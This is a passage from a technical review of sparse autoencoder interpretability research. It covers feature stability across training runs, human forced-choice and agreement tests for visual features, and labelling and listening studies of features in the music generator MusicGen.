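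Stable features fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for the difference. Removing the unstable features still barely changed the explained variance and made GPT-2's predictions only slightly worse, while removing the stable ones did far more damage. The automatic explanations of the two groups also differ. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively.

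The unstable features aren't just noise, though. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds these three:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, -2, 1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(1, 2, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 1, -2)$$

The highest cosine similarity between any old and any new direction is 0.67, so no feature returns at the 0.7 threshold. But both sets consist of three perpendicular directions and span the same three-dimensional space, which the second SAE divides differently.

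Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that unstable features from different GPT-2 training runs lie in a shared low-dimensional region. The main directions of one run's unstable features also accounted for much of the variation among another run's. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary worked about as well on another. In artificial data with known features, SAEs likewise recovered a low-dimensional region without recovering the individual features inside it.

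The baseline for the overlap in GPT-2 should be high, because the unstable features occupy much of the activation space. By a measure called effective rank, they occupy about 59–65% of its dimensions, compared with 80–81% for stable features. A random direction would already have around 60% of its squared length in a subspace of that size.

### More data, fewer features

The features could be unstable because the SAEs haven't seen enough data. To test this, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, for three language models (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*). The table shows their results for Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK, and the ReLU SAE uses a penalty on activations.

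| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strictly shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strictly shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

"Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder matchings agree, however low the cosines are, so it can be a poor sign of shared meaning. In one pair with a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the explanation for the 5-million-token feature was about medical words, while its partner's was about mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a cosine above 0.8, both features responded to comparatives such as "more than".

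More data clearly improves the strict score, even long after reconstruction has come close to the reference. But the experiment doesn't compare two seeds trained on equal amounts of data, so it can't show how well the reference's own features would return if it were retrained. The runs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507), which would be extremely unlikely among thousands of features with independent starting weights. If the runs did share starting weights, the table probably overstates how well independent runs would agree.

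Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries learned from smaller and larger samples converge as both samples grow, but only if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique apart from the order of the features. When several dictionaries fit equally well, as in the three-dimensional example, more data doesn't determine which one training produces.

Shrinking the dictionary is another way to raise the score. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for a small Pythia model. The share of live features that were strictly shared rose from under 2% to about 35%, but the penalty also left most of the dictionary's features dead. At $k = 40$, the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Steering with live features that had valid explanations succeeded in 13.0% of trials, up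 from 6.3% without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same ones.

The remedy in *Aligned Training* keeps the dictionary large. It forces the dot product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1, so different runs have less freedom to reach different solutions. Language-model dictionaries trained this way agreed more closely across seeds and had almost no dead features, but Brzozowski and Chung haven't tested the method on images or music.

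### One dictionary for four image generators

The dispute over archetypal SAEs matters for image generation because one study relies on their stability. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) looked for things that generators draw too rarely or too often. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a large web collection, and generated pictures from the captions with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They then ran the real and generated pictures through DINOv2 and decomposed its activations using a relaxed archetypal SAE with 32,000 features. These features therefore describe how DINOv2 represents finished pictures, not the generators' internal activity.

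For each feature $k$, they compared the average activation on generated pictures with that on real ones:

$$\delta(k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{generated average} - \text{real average})}}$$

A value of 0.5 means no difference. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if its value is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. Reaching either threshold requires the averages to differ by about 2.2. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, while wood backgrounds and palm trees were exaggerated. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 had similar profiles, with a correlation of 0.82 across all features. The profile of Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated less with those of PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46).

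Bohacek and colleagues chose the archetypal design to make the study "reproducible and independent of the seed". If the agreement comes mainly from the shared starting point, another team that uses the same cluster centres should get much the same list, but a team that starts from a different point might not.

Some of the findings depend less on the choice of dictionary than others. All four generators are compared on the same 32,000 features, so the comparison is fair with any dictionary. Anyone can check the claim about bird feeders by counting them in the pictures. The number of suppressed concepts and the correlations between generators depend more on the dictionary, because they give each feature equal weight. If a second SAE split bird feeders into three features, the same failure would count three times. The main results come from a single dictionary, and recalculating the correlations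 with a few others trained from different starting points would show how much they vary.

### Aligned autoencoders in music

Musical features can form patterns that return even when their numbering and individual connections change. In *From Isolated feature to Orbits*, Lin and Xia (2026) studied MuQ and MusicFM, two models that analyse music but don't generate it. They shifted the pitch of each recording in steps of one semitone and trained three SAEs together, one for each of three neighbouring versions. At every moment, all three SAEs had to use the same $k$ feature numbers. So if feature 10 in the first SAE responds to C major, feature 10 in the second should respond to C sharp major.

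After training, Lin and Xia searched within one SAE for the feature whose decoder direction best matched this shifted partner, and made it the next link in a chain. Repeating the step leads from C major to C sharp major, then D major, and after twelve steps back to C major. They found such rings for major and minor chords in both models. Given the true chord boundaries, the rings from MuQ identified major and minor chords in Chinese pop songs with 79% accuracy, compared with 81% for a classifier trained on chord labels.

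Lin and Xia tested repeatability by running the whole procedure with four random seeds. Agreement among the three SAEs in one run isn't evidence of repeatability, because the training method ties them together. Feature numbers and many individual links changed across the four runs. When each feature could have up to ten links, the structures that respond to major chords, minor chords and the chord on the fourth note of the scale were recognisable in every run. The strict procedure, which allows each feature only one successor, didn't give the same rings every time.

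The training method favours rings, so it may account for some of this agreement. But it doesn't produce them regardless of the model, since the third ring appeared in MuQ but not in MusicFM. The experiment also offers a way to compare music dictionaries when single features don't match, because two SAEs could both represent the twelve major chords in order even if few of their individual directions match with a cosine above 0.7.

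### The missing test on a diffusion model

No published study appears to have trained an SAE on a diffusion model with several seeds and matched the features across runs. Two separate teams reported the nearest image results, the scores of 0.542 and 0.567 for TopK SAEs on DINOv2. For music generators, the closest evidence is the recurring "distorted rock" feature in MusicGen, which Singh and colleagues matched only by inspection.

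The language-model results are only a rough guide for SDXL Turbo. Its dictionaries are fairly small, and smaller dictionaries tend to match more closely between training runs. They were trained on 384 million vectors, close to the 500 million tokens in the largest run by Ghosh and colleagues, but neighbouring patches of sky or grass in the same image add little new information.

A basic version of the test would train four SAEs on one block of SDXL Turbo, each with different starting weights for both encoder and decoder. One SAE would be the reference, and researchers would count how many of the other three contain a match for each of its features. Three reruns are enough to separate features that nearly always return from those that almost never do, but too few to measure the features in between accurately. A feature that returns half the time would still appear in all three reruns one time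 in eight. Researchers could then steer with matched features on an empty prompt to see whether they produce similar pictures, since directions with a high cosine similarity can still have different visible effects.

Even if a feature returns in many retraining runs, this does not prove that the generator uses it. It shows that the activations and the training method lead to the same direction again, and both can contain artefacts. For example, every new SAE would probably learn the high-variance directions in FLUX.1, whether or not a person could recognise what they represent. The features that Tinaz and colleagues found for one corner or edge of the picture might also return every time. An untrained SAE or a shared initialisation can also produce agreement or plausible labels for reasons unrelated to the generator.

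A feature with a low count may still be valid. The SAE may have learned one of several equivalent descriptions, such as "straw" and "hat" instead of "straw hat". The dictionary may also be too small. If it has room for only one of ten rare instruments, and each is equally likely to be learned, a valid harpsichord feature will return in only one run out of ten on average. This could matter more for images and music than the GPT-2 results suggest, because a user may want to control an unusual texture or instrument even if it adds little to the explained variance.

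A feature's failure to return matters more for some claims than for others. If adding feature 4977 puts tiger stripes on a cat, that effect holds even if no other SAE finds the same direction, because it depends only on SDXL Turbo and that direction in its activity. Retraining does matter for the claim that SDXL Turbo represents tiger stripes as a single unit, because another SAE might divide the same activity into orange fur and dark bands. It also matters for counts of how many features in a block represent texture or how many concepts a generator suppresses. Both kinds of claim need several SAEs trained from starting points that really differ.

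## Forced-choice tests and human agreement on visual features

Even if a feature appears in every training run, researchers still have to judge whether it means anything. They usually do this by looking through its top-activating examples, and they may use the same informal check to choose which SAE to keep. The developers of one SAE for CLIP, with 81,920 features, knew of no good metric for human interpretability, so they chose between training runs by looking at sample pictures of the features from each.

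Choosing the SAE whose sampled features look best favors lucky samples. Suppose five SAEs are equally good, half the features in each look meaningful, and someone inspects 20 random features from each. In the best-looking sample, about 63% of the features will look meaningful on average. In a fresh sample from the same SAE, the average would be about 50%. Picture galleries have a similar selection bias. If only 2% of the 5,120 features in one SDXL Turbo block looked clean, there would still be about 100 of them, more than enough to fill a gallery.

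Any ten top-activating examples also tend to look alike, because the images from a very large collection that score highest along the same direction, even a random one, often have something in common. People are quick to find a common thread, and ten beach photographs might share sand, water, sky, sunlight and a horizon. *Concept Retrieval* (2025), a paper on image search, includes a check for this. Participants first judge whether a set of images shares a concept, then look for that concept in other images, including a random one where they shouldn't find it.

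### Choosing between two new images

Vision researchers developed a stricter test for units in image classifiers. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants saw reference images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it as weakly as possible. They then saw two new photographs and chose which one they thought would also activate the unit strongly. The network's activations determine the right answer, so nobody has to judge whether a unit "makes sense". Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

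The units were channels of Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet, with each channel's activation averaged over the whole picture. The experiment compared natural photographs as references with synthetic feature visualizations, which a program makes by starting from noise and changing the pixels to raise a unit's activation. The ten participants in the first experiment were right 92% of the time with natural references and 82% with synthetic ones, although many researchers had expected synthetic images to isolate what a unit responds to. Participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural references. Without any references they were close to chance, so strongly activating photographs do not simply stand out.

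A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied how many reference images people saw. With only one strongly activating image, they scored 73% for natural references and about 65% for synthetic ones. With nine strong and nine weak references, they scored 91% and 72%. Galleries that show only a feature's strongest images therefore leave out useful information. People who knew this kind of network well did no better than others.

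In the first experiment, hand-picked units were not significantly easier than random ones, so selection bias may have mattered little, although scores above 90% leave little room for a difference. Borowski and colleagues also found that difficult units tended to have varied reference images or patterns that matched no obvious human concept. They were often surprised that participants chose correctly and couldn't explain how.

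### Nine models and less extreme images

The first experiments made the task as easy as possible by using the most extreme images. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test with nine models and 767 units, and also made it harder. About 30 crowd workers judged each unit. Each worker had to pass practice trials before answering 40 real questions mixed with five obvious ones meant to catch inattentive workers. Only 76,000 of more than 130,000 responses passed the quality checks.

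With natural references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine models. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from 1 million to 400 million images, but neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to interpret. Newer designs such as ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did slightly worse than GoogLeNet.

The harder versions used two models and kept the same references, but took the new photographs from less extreme points in the unit's activation range. Accuracy fell sharply even when these photographs came from the 99th percentile instead of the very top, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy in the first version weren't always easy in the harder ones. People who recognise what a unit's top images share may therefore know little about how it responds to other images.

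An SAE would need a different version of this test. A feature that fires on fewer than 1% of images has an activation of zero at the 99th percentile, so the percentiles would have to be computed only over the images on which it fires. The weak references would also be less informative, because a classifier channel's weakest images can have a pattern of their own, while an SAE feature is inactive on most images. If the wrong answer is a random inactive image, people can choose correctly with only a rough idea of the feature, just as broad labels pass when the negatives are random. A better wrong answer would resemble the reference images without activating the feature.

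Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether units that activate sparsely are easier to interpret, and found no meaningful relation. This is a reason to test whether sparse features are easier for people to understand instead of assuming it. It doesn't refute the case for SAEs, because the units came from ordinary networks.

The main obstacle is cost. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and about $25,000. At the same rate, testing one SDXL Turbo dictionary with 5,120 features would cost about $18,000, and the study of that model used four such dictionaries.

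### An image-similarity model in place of people

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the forced-choice test. Their Machine Interpretability Score uses DreamSim, a model of image similarity that learned from human judgements. Let $E_+$ and $E_-$ be the strong and weak references, $q_+$ and $q_-$ the two new photographs, and $s(q, E)$ the average similarity between a photograph and a set of references. The predicted probability of a correct choice is

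$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta_+ - \Delta_-}{0.16}\right), \qquad \Delta_\pm = s(q_\pm, E_+) - s(q_\pm, E_-)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. (The paper prints 0.16 as a multiplier, but then $p$ could never exceed 0.66, and some units score 0.99.)

Suppose the strongly activating photograph has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, so $\Delta_+$ is 0.30. If the other photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.40, $\Delta_-$ is −0.05. Then $\Delta_+ - \Delta_-$ is 0.35, which gives $p \approx 0.90$. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such pairs.

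The score correlated with human accuracy at 0.98 across models and 0.80 across individual units. Only about 30 people judged each unit, so random variation in their answers would limit even a perfect predictor to a correlation of about 0.82. To test predictions made in advance, Zimmermann and colleagues then chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two models and gave them to 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with a correlation of 0.85.

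They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on the internals of AI models, describes such automation as generally assuming that manual analysis is the bottleneck. The costs of forced-choice tests support this assumption.

The evidence for the score comes from classifier units and mostly from extreme images. Like the CLIP score for specificity, the score compares whole pictures, so it could underrate features such as the one for animal print, where a person might still spot the pattern. Before using the score to judge a generator's SAE, researchers should also run the human version of the test on a sample of its features.

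### Seeing, naming, predicting and steering

Researchers may call a feature interpretable because people succeed at any of four different tasks.

| Task | Question for the participant | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| seeing a commonality | Do these pictures have something in common? | none |
| naming it | What do they have in common? | none |
| predicting activation | Which new picture activates the feature? | the feature's activations |
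| predicting steering | Which change will the feature make? | the generator's output |

Suppose again that a straw-hat feature's top images all show beaches too. Everyone sees that the pictures are alike, and many will name the feature "beach". They may still predict its activation correctly if the new picture that strongly activates it shows both a hat and a beach. But they would wrongly expect steering with the feature to add a beach, when it adds a hat. People can also predict activation correctly without naming the feature, as Borowski and colleagues saw with their difficult units.

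In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of Inception V1 and made two copies, one with a grey or coloured square over the part that mattered most to the unit and the other with a square over the part that mattered least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

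The main comparison involved 250 crowd workers in five groups. The group without reference images was right 60% of the time, probably because people could guess that a unit responds to the main object and not to a patch of blue sky. The other groups saw nine reference images, which were synthetic, natural, a mixture, or natural with everything blurred except the most important region. They scored between 66% and 68%. References added only six to eight percentage points here, compared with a rise from about 50% to 92% when people chose between two photographs.

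Even this experiment doesn't test steering, because participants predict how covering part of a picture affects a feature's activation, not how changing the activation affects the output. Xu and colleagues similarly warn that interpreting a feature doesn't establish that it can control generation.

To test steering directly, researchers could show participants a feature's top-activating examples and then two pictures generated from the same prompt and seed. One picture would be steered with that feature and the other with a different feature from the same block, at equal strength. Participants would choose the picture that fits the examples. Both pictures need to be steered because participants could otherwise pick the one that looked distorted.

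### Agreement between raters

The first two tasks have no known right answer, so researchers often report how well raters agree. Raw agreement can look much better than it is. Suppose two raters each call 80 of 100 features meaningful:

| | Rater B: meaningful | Rater B: not meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: meaningful | 66 | 14 |
| Rater A: not meaningful | 14 | 6 |

They agree on 72% of the features. But if both had answered at random, each saying "meaningful" 80% of the time, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

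$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.72 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.125$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With 100 features, raters who ignored the pictures would do at least this well about one time in six. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that values above 0.6 are acceptable and those above 0.8 are strong. Fleiss' kappa is the equivalent for more than two raters.

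Kappa can be low even when raters are careful. In *PanoDiff-SR* (2025), experienced and early-career dentists tried to distinguish real dental X-rays from generated ones, and both groups agreed only moderately. According to the paper, only some of the images contained useful cues, so the dentists had to guess on the others. It also notes that raters who use the scale differently can have a lower kappa even if they rank the images the same way. For SAE features, a low kappa could mean that many features are unclear or that the raters have different standards for "meaningful".

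High agreement between raters, as measured by kappa, doesn't prove that their interpretation is correct, since two people can both mistake a straw-hat feature for a beach feature. Adding sets of random images would help to interpret the result, because raters who also call those sets meaningful are seeing patterns that aren't there. In forced-choice tests, agreement matters less because each answer is right or wrong.

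### Few people have judged generator features directly

There are few human studies of SAE features in image generators and apparently none in video generators. In most of them, participants judge edited images. In *CASL* (2026), which compared several editing methods, ten participants saw an original image, a target such as "smiling" and the edited image. They rated on a ten-point scale how well the change matched the target and, separately, how much else had changed. In *SAEdit* (2025), participants compared two methods on 20 randomly chosen edits, each at three strengths. They judged, among other things, which method better preserved the person's identity.

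These questions are useful for choosing an editing tool, but they reveal less about the features. Participants know what the edit is supposed to do, so they can't discover that the feature means something else. Their ratings also depend on the steering strength, so a good feature could get a poor rating at the wrong strength. In *CASL*, strengths ranged from 16 for some changes to churches to 160 for narrow eyes.

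A larger study, *ELROND* (2026), collected 764 comparisons from 40 evaluators, who chose between collages of the same concept, such as a car or a monster. It tested directions from PCA, not an SAE, against ordinary SDXL and two other methods.

Random directions are a more useful control than rival editing methods for judging a feature. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), three raters recognised the target in 12 of 20 images after an SAE-based intervention, compared with 2 of 20 after a matched random one. This shows that the chosen intervention had a specific effect, though for a single concept. Annotators in *DifFRACT* also judged interventions and agreed well on what had changed.

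None of these studies tests whether people who have seen a generator feature's activating images can predict its activation on new ones. *D-Scope* scores its 150 SAEs with automatic measures, and its human annotators labelled what pictures contained, not what features meant. The most similar studies are a listening study of MusicGen's features and the user study for the MonoSemanticity score, which rates features in image encoders.

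### Matching features that have no name

In human tests, people may overlook features they have no word for, which is a serious problem if the test depends on naming. The annotators in *GAN Dissection* couldn't agree on a word for most of the units they checked, but many of those units may still have had a visible pattern, such as an arrangement of light.

Matching tasks avoid this problem because participants only have to point to a picture. Borowski and colleagues found that people did well in most layers of Inception V1, including early ones that respond to stripes, textures and colours. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) describes a version that uses only groups of images. Participants see 24 images from one end of a channel's range and choose which of two other groups matches them, one from the same end and one from the opposite end. The matching group shares no images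 with the original 24. The experiment covers 50 channels in each of several vision models, including an untrained one, which shows how well people can match images when the network has learned nothing.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) used a matching test to compare SAE dictionaries from different image encoders. Participants saw the top images for one feature and two sets of top images from another encoder's dictionary, one for the feature with the same number and one for a random feature. Eight volunteers, all colleagues or relatives of the researchers, completed 2,063 trials.

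| Pair of features | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| dictionaries trained without alignment | 51.7% |
| aligned dictionaries, low automatic score | 58.6% |
| aligned dictionaries, high automatic score | 66.5% |

The first row is the control. Without alignment, two features have the same number only by chance, so participants should score about 50%, and they did. The automatic score measures whether a classifier built on one dictionary's feature still works with its partner. Participants agreed with it on average, but 66.5% is about what they would get if they knew the answer in a third of the trials and guessed in the rest. Results also varied much more between features than between participants, so a similar study would gain more from adding features than from adding participants.

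The same design could test whether features reappear after retraining. Researchers could show people the top images for an old feature and ask which of two new features matches it, instead of relying on a cosine similarity above 0.7. The wrong answer should be a close neighbour of the right one in the new dictionary, because a random feature would make the task too easy.

Matching tests still miss some real features, because some patterns can't be seen in a set of whole pictures. For example, Tinaz and colleagues found corner and edge features whose activating pictures usually share neither a subject nor a simple visual property. People would probably match these pictures at chance level, but if they also saw where each feature fires, a corner feature would be among the easiest to match. A low score can therefore mean either that the feature has no pattern or that its pattern isn't visible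 in whole pictures, and repeating the test with activation maps would help to tell which.

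## Labels and listening tests for features in MusicGen

Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) tested MusicGen's features with automatic labels and human listeners. They first posted the study as *Discovering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, and the ICLR 2026 version added steering. They ran about 160,000 clips, mostly ten seconds long, through the small and large versions of MusicGen and trained SAEs on five layers of each. The dictionaries had between 4,096 and 65,536 features, with $k$ set to 32 or 100.

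### Which features passed the filter

Singh and colleagues kept a feature only if it fired in 1% to 25% of the validation tracks, which left 4,697 features. They considered rarer features too poorly covered to interpret and more common ones too diffuse. The upper limit could exclude a feature that detects drums or singing perfectly, because so much music has them. Whether a feature meets the lower limit depends on the collection, so one for Javanese gamelan might fail here but pass in an Indonesian archive.

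A feature counted as active in a track if it fired on a single token, and a ten-second clip has 500 tokens. The filter therefore depends heavily on dictionary size. With 65,536 features and $k = 32$, the average feature fires on 32/65,536 = 0.05% of tokens. If those tokens were scattered at random, the feature would be active in about 22% of clips and would pass the filter even if it had no musical meaning. With 4,096 features, the average rises to 0.8% of tokens, and a feature firing at random would be active in 98% of clips and fail.

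Real features don't all fire equally often, which could partly explain why some SAEs on the large model kept several thousand features while layers of the small model generally kept no more than 100. The number of surviving features is therefore a poor measure of how many musical concepts a model represents.

One SAE on layer 2, the earliest layer in the study, supplied 2,344 of the 4,697 features. In the large model, automatic labels fitted features from later layers better, so results for the whole pool depend heavily on a layer whose features are harder to label.

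### Labels from Gemini and from fixed classifiers

Singh and colleagues labelled features in two ways. In the first, they joined the ten clips that most activated a feature into one recording and gave it to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They asked the model what all the clips shared, which presupposes that they shared something. The model returned several concepts with confidence scores and an overall name.

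The second method used Essentia, an open-source library for audio analysis. Six of its classifiers each contributed two to four tags from fixed lists of genres, moods, instruments and general descriptions. Like the segmentation model in *GAN Dissection*, they can only return concepts on their lists.

CLAP then scored each label by the cosine similarity between the label's vector and those of the feature's clips. Essentia's best labels scored higher than Gemini's best, though the two distributions overlapped. Taking the best of several candidates raises the score even if none of them is right, so a labelling method that produces more candidates has an advantage. If the scores of wrong labels followed a bell curve, the best of ten would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

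Singh and colleagues also compared four versions of Gemini, and the oldest, 1.5 Flash, received the highest CLAP scores. It may be the best at labeling music, or the newer models may have written more detailed labels that CLAP couldn't match to the sound.

### How well CLAP agrees with listeners

CLAP learns from pairs of recordings and captions, and treats each pair as a perfect match even if the caption leaves out much of what is audible. *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) compared CLAP's scores with listeners' ratings of how well 2,405 texts matched their sounds. The rank correlation was only 0.28 for LAION-CLAP, the version that Singh and colleagues used. *RELATE* (Kanamori, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025), which supplied those ratings, made a similar comparison for each type of sound and found a correlation of 0.186 for music.

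Most of that material was everyday sound, but a test on generated music gave a similar result. In *MIRA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked music experts whether 100 clips met specific requirements, such as a certain instrument or mood. CLAP's rank correlation with the experts was 0.245, while Music Flamingo, an audio-language model specialised in music, reached 0.690. On picking the better of two clips, CLAP agreed with the experts 63% of the time and Music Flamingo 80%, where guessing would give 50%.

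Averaging over a feature's ten clips should remove some of this noise, so CLAP may rank features better than it ranks single clips. But averaging can't correct a consistent bias, and there is evidence that CLAP has one. In *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery*, Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the audio vectors of CLAP and a similar model. For each of 20 common tags, they selected the features whose decoder directions were closest to the tag's text vector. These features often stayed inactive on music with that tag, and a classifier that used them to detect the tag did about as well as chance. Text and audio vectors lie in somewhat different parts of the shared space, so a feature's direction can be close to the text vector for "piano" even if the feature isn't active on piano music.

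Gemini's labels also have problems. In *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?*, Li, Liu and Wang (2026) reused an SAE by Singh and colleagues to predict how highly listeners would rate generated music. They then examined the features most associated with high and low ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a professional music producer independently described the same two-second excerpts.

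| Associated with | Gemini | Producer |
|---|---|---|
| high ratings | classical, string | string classical |
| high ratings | folk, melancholic | flute texture |
| low ratings | classical, calm | random high-frequency noise |
| low ratings | rock, energetic | big noise, random trumpet |

The producer's descriptions fit the ratings much better, although they are only one person's opinion. Gemini gave ordinary genre labels to excerpts that the producer heard as noise. Labels based on top-activating examples also depend on the collection the examples come from. This collection consisted of generated clips, some of them poor, so a feature that fires on noise here might still fire on calm classical music in real recordings.

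### What the 80 participants judged

Singh and colleagues checked the labels with 80 people, 40 for each method. Each person reviewed ten features, so the 400 features per method received about one judgement each. For each feature, participants heard three activating clips, chose the best of five labels and rated how confident they were that it described what the clips had in common. Average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for Essentia labels and 3.19 for Gemini labels. Confidence was high for 71% of features with Essentia labels and 47% with Gemini labels.

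Participants read in the instructions that the sounds had "a common pattern or feature", and the five options didn't include "none of these". A participant who heard nothing in common still had to choose a label and could express doubt only through the confidence rating. Sets of three random clips would have been a useful control. If participants' average confidence on those sets had been 3, Gemini's 3.19 would mean very little.

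Listeners can be very confident in the best available label even when it is not the right one. If a feature fires only on harpsichords, most people would confidently choose "classical" over "rock" or "techno". As with "red objects" for the fire-engine feature, people can't tell from activating examples alone that the label is too broad. Essentia's lead could therefore be partly due to broad, familiar words that are easy to feel sure about.

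One judgement per feature also makes it impossible to measure agreement between raters. Participants wrote their own label for each feature, which could be a stricter check on the automatic labels. But they did so after seeing the five options, which may have influenced what they wrote.

### Steering and the listening test

Singh and colleagues also steered MusicGen with its features and used CLAP to check whether the output had moved closer to each feature's own examples, so this test needed no labels. This worked for 268 of the 1,071 features they tested, with rates from 15% to 35% depending on the setting. The other features may have no audible effect, may need a different steering strength, or may change something that CLAP misses. Singh and colleagues don't report the same figure for random directions, so some of the 268 could be due to chance.

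In the listening test, ten people each judged ten sets of three clips, choosing the clip in each set that came closest to a feature's examples. One clip was unsteered, one was steered with the feature, and one was steered with a random direction of equal size. People chose the clip steered with the feature 66 times out of 100 and each of the others 17 times. We would expect this result if the effect was clear in about half the sets and people guessed in the rest.

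The random direction is a good control because any strong steering can change the music. If listeners had just picked the clip that sounded altered, they should have picked the randomly steered clip more often than the unsteered one. The two tied, which is reassuring unless the random steering was too weak to hear. Directions of equal size can differ greatly in their effect because later layers respond more to some than to others. Steering the third clip with a different feature would be a harder test.

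The clips came from the 50 features that CLAP ranked as most steerable. The result therefore shows that people can often hear the effects that CLAP rates highest, but not how often steering works for a typical feature. It also can't show whether some features have effects that are obvious to people but that CLAP doesn't detect. Both questions could have been answered by testing a random sample of all 1,071 features.

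The statistics also overstate the certainty. The reported chi-squared value of 48.02 matches a test that compares 100 independent answers with an equal three-way split. But each listener gave ten answers, and these are related because some people listen more carefully than others. If the correlation between one person's answers were 0.3, the 100 answers would carry about as much information as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 27 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from about 9 to 18 percentage points. Even then, the preference for the feature's clip would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

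A larger study, *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues, 2026), compared SAE steering with a simpler method in ACE-Step, a music generator related to diffusion models. The simpler method steers along the mean difference between activations with and without a concept. Thirty-two listeners gave 1,279 ratings of changes to piano, female vocals and tempo. On a five-point scale for adding the concept without damaging the rest of the music, SAE steering averaged 3.22, and the simpler method averaged 3.32 when applied to the same few layers.

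The SAE had done slightly better on the automatic scores, including the one based on CLAP. The ratings show that an SAE can supply a useful control for a known concept, but they don't test what any single feature means, because each SAE direction was a sum of several features chosen for the concept.

### Features that sound coherent but have no usual name

Besides the wavering bells and the single held note, Singh and colleagues found a feature for electronic beeps, buzzes and glitches, and another for a romantic style of computer-controlled piano with even timing and little variation in loudness. They labelled these examples by hand.

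A label-based score is likely to be low for such features, as it would be for a feature that fires on unrelated sounds. Singh and colleagues suggest using the CLAP score as a second filter on labels, but that could remove features from which we might learn something new about music. If a related term such as "church bells" raises the score, the feature passes the filter with a misleading label.

They also calculated a score that needs no label, the average CLAP similarity between a feature's top clips. It is the musical counterpart of the specificity score for SDXL Turbo, and it generally increased in later layers. A feature with similar clips but a poor label score would be worth listening to more closely. The similarity score could pick out the wavering bells this way, but clips of a piano, a trumpet and a violin each holding one note may have low CLAP similarity. The single-note feature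 could then score poorly on both measures even though the pattern is easy to hear. A forced-choice test with new clips would be a fairer way to judge it.

### Measuring pitch, loudness and timbre

Some properties of sound can be measured without a label or a judge model such as CLAP. Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) used such measurements as a partial ground truth in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on the compressed sound representations of three audio codecs, including EnCodec, the codec family that MusicGen uses. The SAE features therefore describe the format a generator works in rather than activity inside the generator.

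For every short frame of audio, software measured pitch, loudness and brightness, the last as a stand-in for timbre. Paek and colleagues divided pitch into 66 classes and the other two into 20 each. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the class from the feature activations $f$:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wf + b)$$

Each row of $W$ shows how much every feature contributes to one class, such as the note C5. Adding that row to the feature activations should move the sound towards C5. In a chorale example, stronger edits changed the target property while mostly preserving the other two.

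| Property | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| pitch | 75–87% |
| loudness, EnCodec | 56–63% |
| loudness, other codecs | 17–49% |
| timbre | 17–46% |

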